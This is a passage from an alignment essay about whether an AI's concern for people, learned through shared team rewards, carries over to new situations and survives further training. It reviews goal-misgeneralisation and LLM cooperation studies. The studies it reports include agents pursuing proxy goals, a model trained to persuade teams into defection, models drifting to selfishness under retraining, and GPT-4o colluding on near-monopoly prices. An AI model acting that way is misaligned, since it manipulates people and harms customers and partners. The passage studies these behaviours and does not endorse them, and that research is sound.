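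*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) considers agents that recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do. This could help a machine in an unfamiliar building. But if the machine has put out the bins a thousand times, it may not recognise the situation as unfamiliar when a woman is lying beside them, so it may not ask for help. The approach also requires an available expert who cares about her.

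More varied training worked in CoinRun because the agent was still rewarded for reaching the coin wherever it was. An assistance game could benefit in the same way, since its reward counts the person's payoff in each new situation. But if a team score counts only meals, training in a thousand different kitchens would make the machine better at serving meals, and nothing in the reward would train it to care about the cook.

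### Concern as a misgeneralised goal

For a machine that trains on a team score, concern for the cook would itself be a case of goal misgeneralisation, because the reward is for meals and a machine that helps her up from the ice is pursuing something else. Supporters of the kinship argument therefore have to hope that training goes wrong in this particular way. This hope has some basis, because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, love arose in people in much the same way.

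Another of their experiments gives this hope some support. An agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test reversed that ratio. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had apparently come to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than only as a means of opening chests.

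In a kitchen game where the machine and a human cook share a score, the cook matters to the machine as a means of making meals. If the machine has always needed her, it might keep looking after her once it no longer needs her, just as the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. That result is the best experimental reason to think an AI's concern for people could outlast its dependence on them.

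The comparison is limited, however, because the agent learned to seek keys, and keys have no welfare. A machine that came to value cooks in the same way might try to keep a cook in the kitchen when she wanted to leave, or try to acquire more cooks. To develop concern for her, it would have to value her welfare in particular.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn stand-ins that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. Passing the onions on time is simple and happens hundreds of times a night, whereas the cook's wellbeing is complicated, and a machine that sees her only at work gets little information about it. Training the machine on human text first would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it.

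When an AI's reward is the person's own payoff, concern for her is the correct generalisation. The danger is that the AI learns to pursue an easier substitute, such as making her smile. The two-phase assistance game rules out such a substitute by definition.

### Cooperation in unfamiliar games

Language models offer more direct evidence about transfer, because researchers can train a model in one social situation and test it in another. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. It uses the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each team discusses its move and then votes to play Black (cooperate) or Red (defect). Each team gains 3 points if both play Black and loses 3 if both play Red. If only one plays Red, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count three, five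 and ten times as much.

Playing Black instead of Red lowers a team's score by 3 and raises the other team's by 9, whatever the other team does. A team that cares only about its own points should therefore always play Red, and one that values the other team's points more than a third as much as its own should always play Black.

The researchers had a strong language model play 10,000 games and kept the examples in which it cooperated and gave principled reasons that didn't depend on what the other team had done. They then trained a smaller model to imitate these examples. In versions of the game with unfamiliar stories, adding one copy of the trained model to a team with four ordinary models raised the team's cooperation from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. A team of only trained models cooperated 95.6 per cent of the time. Training the same small model on general reasoning problems instead had little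 effect, and a team of five such models cooperated only 31 per cent of the time.

The rise to 62.2 per cent came mostly from persuasion. When the trained model could state its vote but give no arguments, its team cooperated only 38 per cent of the time. The method can also teach a model to argue for defection. One such model cut cooperation from 62 to 13 per cent when it was placed among ordinary models of another kind.

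Hsing and colleagues next tested the trained model in Sugarscape, a simulation where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive and trade to get what they lack. An agent can agree to a trade and then keep its goods. The researchers compared 100 trained models with 100 ordinary ones and instructed both groups to exploit others. The trained models completed 91.5 per cent of their trades and the ordinary ones 21.6 per cent. In the trained group 85 per cent avoided starvation, compared with 13 per cent in the ordinary group.

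This transfer is impressive because trading goods in pairs is quite different from voting in a team, and the instructions favored the opposite behavior. Keeping a promise also meant giving something up, since an agent could gain from cheating in any single trade. But these agents need trade to survive, so among others who kept their promises, an agent gained more from cooperating than it gave up. A model with no concern for anyone could therefore behave the same way. All the partners were also machines, and the training was by imitation, with no shared reward.

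Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, come closer to the kinship argument because they did train with a reward. Their language models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against programs or other models. One of the rewards was the model's own payoff plus its opponent's, which is an engineered relatedness of 1. They report that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy and that some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had generalised. In all of these games, two players choose between actions and a table gives their payoffs, so a model could do well by learning to read such tables.

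*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents that all ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2. The teams couldn't retrain the model, but they could write programs around it that gave it a memory or a method for making decisions. The agents then met unfamiliar simulated characters in new versions of five social situations. In one, friends had to agree on a pub. In another, workers had to decide whether to strike for higher pay, knowing that anyone who kept working would earn a wage during the strike.

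The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple "rational" baseline agent, and several participants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios. Scores tended to be lower where success required persuasion or coordination. The low scores reflect a lack of skill as much as a lack of motive, because an agent that cared deeply about its friends but couldn't persuade them to go to the same pub would also score badly. A machine could care about people and still be little help to a stranger, much as the Overcooked agents worked well only with familiar partners.

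Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate two kinds of player in prisoner's dilemmas where the second player sees the first player's choice before deciding. They worked out the best choices in 400 of these games for a player that cares only about its own payoff, and trained one copy of the model on those choices. They trained another copy on the choices of a partly Kantian player, which gives equal weight to its own expected payoff and to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does.

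They then tested both copies in other games. In the trust game, one player can give money to a second player, the money grows, and the second player can return a share or keep it all.

| Player | Returns cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Returns money in the trust game |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 33% |
| Original GPT-4o | 98% | 95% |
| Copy trained on self-interest | 0% | 55% |
| Copy trained on partly Kantian choices | 89% | 88% |

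The Kantian copy is weak evidence on whether training can create cooperation, because the original model was already more cooperative than the copy and far more cooperative than people. The points were hypothetical, and the instructions didn't say who the other player was. The self-interested copy is more informative. After training on 400 examples, a model that had nearly always repaid cooperation never did. It also returned money much less often in the trust game, which it had not been trained on, although a purely selfish player would never have returned any.

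### When training continues

Developers rarely train a model only once. They may update it or adapt it to a new job, and the new reward may give no weight to any concern for humans that the old one produced.

Further training can remove concern without anybody intending it. Suppose a machine helps 95 per cent of the time in some situation, which is odds of 19 to 1. In its new job, helping lowers its score, and each update multiplies those odds by 0.9. After 28 updates the machine helps about half the time, and after 70 it helps about 1 per cent of the time. If such situations never come up in the new training, no update directly discourages helping. But the same parameters contribute to many behaviours, so a change made for one purpose can affect others. When Hsing and colleagues compared their model before and after its training in cooperation, it solved 83 of 164 programming problems both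 times, but after the training it solved 13 that it had failed before and failed 13 that it had solved.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make cooperative models selfish. They trained models from several families by having each play against a copy of itself for its own points. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the actions, every model at first earned more than purely selfish players would, then drifted towards selfish play. In two more complicated games, some models cooperated briefly before becoming selfish, while others started badly and became selfish without cooperating first.

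In one of those games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, and which player values them more changes from round to round. Each player sends the other a message and then says how many coins it wants. If both ask for all ten, each gets five, and they earn 50 and 5 points. If the player who values the coins less lets the other have them all, it gives up 5 points and the other gains 50. Over many rounds, both would earn much more if each did this when the other valued the coins more. But the trained models told each other honestly how much they valued the coins and then both asked for all of them.

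Each model was trained on its own points, and no engineer wrote a reward for greed. Roughly the same thing would happen if a company took the kitchen machine and trained it to negotiate with suppliers. The models had learned some cooperative habits from human text and the developers' earlier training, but those habits didn't withstand the new training.

Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' points, which is a team reward with weights of 1 and 1. These models cooperated fully with each other. When they met the selfish models, they kept giving up coins and the selfish models took the maximum. This is some of the clearest evidence that a shared return can produce helping that continues with an unfamiliar partner, even when the helper loses points. It doesn't establish concern, because a fixed habit of leaving coins to whichever player values them more would produce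 the same result. The partners were again machines, and the models were playing the same game they had trained on.

To avoid such exploitation, the researchers adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. When a model has recently done better than expected, the method favours actions that benefit its partner. When the model has done worse, the method favours actions that hurt its partner. The models learned something like tit-for-tat, in which each player does what the other did last. They cooperated with cooperative partners and did not let selfish ones exploit them. When another model trained against one of them, it could get the most reward by learning to cooperate.

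This makes cooperation more stable when training continues, but also more conditional. Such a machine could treat a cook who slows down after burning her hand as a partner who has stopped cooperating. A machine that deals with strangers may need some defence against exploitation, but it would have to distinguish people who won't contribute from people who can't.

A value might be harder to lose if the machine approves of it, as Hinton suggests of a mother's love and as Soares's critics argue about reflection. But the engineers control the machine's next training run, whether or not it approves of the value. They could protect its concern by including chances to help that require it to give something up in each new round of training, rewarding help, and checking afterwards how it behaves in other situations.

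### Who has tested costly help

| Study | What shaped the models | Partners in the test | Cost of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsing and colleagues | Imitating cooperative arguments | Machines | Points, or sugar and spice |
| Tennant and colleagues | Moral rewards, including the sum of both payoffs | Programs or models | Points |
| Lu and colleagues | Imitating choices derived from a formula | An unspecified participant | Hypothetical points |
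| Piche and colleagues | Own points, or the sum of both players' points | Machines | Points |
| Smith and colleagues | No new training | Simulated characters | Varied with the scenario |
| Backmann and colleagues | No new training | Mostly programs with fixed choices | Points, and sometimes an early end to the game |

No published study appears to have trained a machine on a return it shared with real people and then tested whether it would help people in other settings when doing so left it worse off. McKee and colleagues' coin experiment has some elements of such a study, but its agents trained without people and then played with them in the same game.

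Giving up points is also a sacrifice only in a limited sense. If nobody computes a reward after training, a model that gives up points loses nothing it needs, and the points matter to it only if it has learned to value them. The tests can still be useful, because a model that has learned to pursue points and gives them up for someone else is acting against one of its own goals, which is what a sacrifice would mean for a model. But researchers would first have to show that it pursues points when nobody else is affected.

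### Whom the concern would reach

Even if concern survives, it may be for the wrong party. The machine's training partner, its later user, people in general and other AI systems could all deserve its concern, and their interests may conflict. Suppose the restaurant's owner asks the machine which staff to lay off. The owner is now the user, and the cook, who was the machine's training partner, is only one of the people being discussed. A machine that cares about the cook might give the owner biased advice, while one that cares only about its user might recommend dismissing the cook without considering what the job means to her.

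Who benefits from the machine's learned concern depends on what it learned to recognise. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although the reward had never favoured colour over shape. A kitchen machine could similarly attach its concern to human beings, to whoever wears an apron, or to whoever shares its score. Developers usually train with simulated partners, so the later partner most like those in training may be another machine.

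Hsing and colleagues' simulation offers a hint of this. They mixed trained models with an altruistic starting personality into a population of ordinary, neutral ones. Trades between two altruists succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time, compared with around 80 per cent for trades between an altruist and a neutral agent. The agents that had learned to cooperate therefore gained most from each other, though they may not have preferred their own kind. A trade needs two willing parties, and the neutral agents may have been the ones that backed out.

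Cooperation between AI models can harm people. If two sellers both keep their prices high, each earns more at their customers' expense. Lu and colleagues had their models set prices as competing firms. When the instructions implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o, which had been very cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, set the highest prices, close to monopoly levels. The self-interested copy charged less, and the partly Kantian copy charged the least.

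The Kantian copy's low prices are surprising because a firm that asked what would earn it most if both firms did the same would choose the monopoly price. Yet this copy charged less than a self-interested firm should, even with instructions that emphasised competition. It may have learned something broader than the formula behind its examples, perhaps by linking them to what people have written about morality and fair prices. Customers benefited in this case, although neither the prisoner's dilemmas nor the formula had included anyone like them. It is encouraging that good treatment extended to outsiders, but nobody designed this result, and another model might make a less helpful connection.

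Human teammates offer a comparison. In 2020 the political scientist Salma Mousa published a field experiment in northern Iraq with Christian amateur footballers whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. She randomly assigned some to all-Christian teams and others to teams that also included Muslims. Teammates shared wins and losses for a season, much as the cook and the machine share a score.

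Playing on a mixed team improved how Christians treated Muslims within the league. Christians from mixed teams were more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and six months later they were more likely to be training with Muslims, some of whom may have been former teammates. They were also more likely to vote for a Muslim from an opposing team to receive a sportsmanship award.

Behavior towards strangers changed little. Christians from mixed teams were not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city, or to attend a social event for both communities. Their attitudes towards Muslims in general didn't change consistently either.

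Playing on a shared team produced goodwill that outlasted the season and extended to other players in the league, but mostly not to people outside it. The players were adults who could already care about others, and they had every opportunity to infer that what was true of their Muslim teammates might be true of other Muslims. It would probably be no easier for a machine whose concern began with a team score to extend that concern beyond its teammates.

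However, the measures differed in difficulty as well as in who benefited. Voting for an opponent is easy, while going to Mosul took time and, so soon after the war, perhaps some courage. Some players may have felt warmly towards Muslim strangers and still not wanted to make the trip. A test of a machine could avoid this problem by letting it give up ten meals to help someone in trouble, whether that person is its old teammate, a cook from another kitchen or someone walking past.
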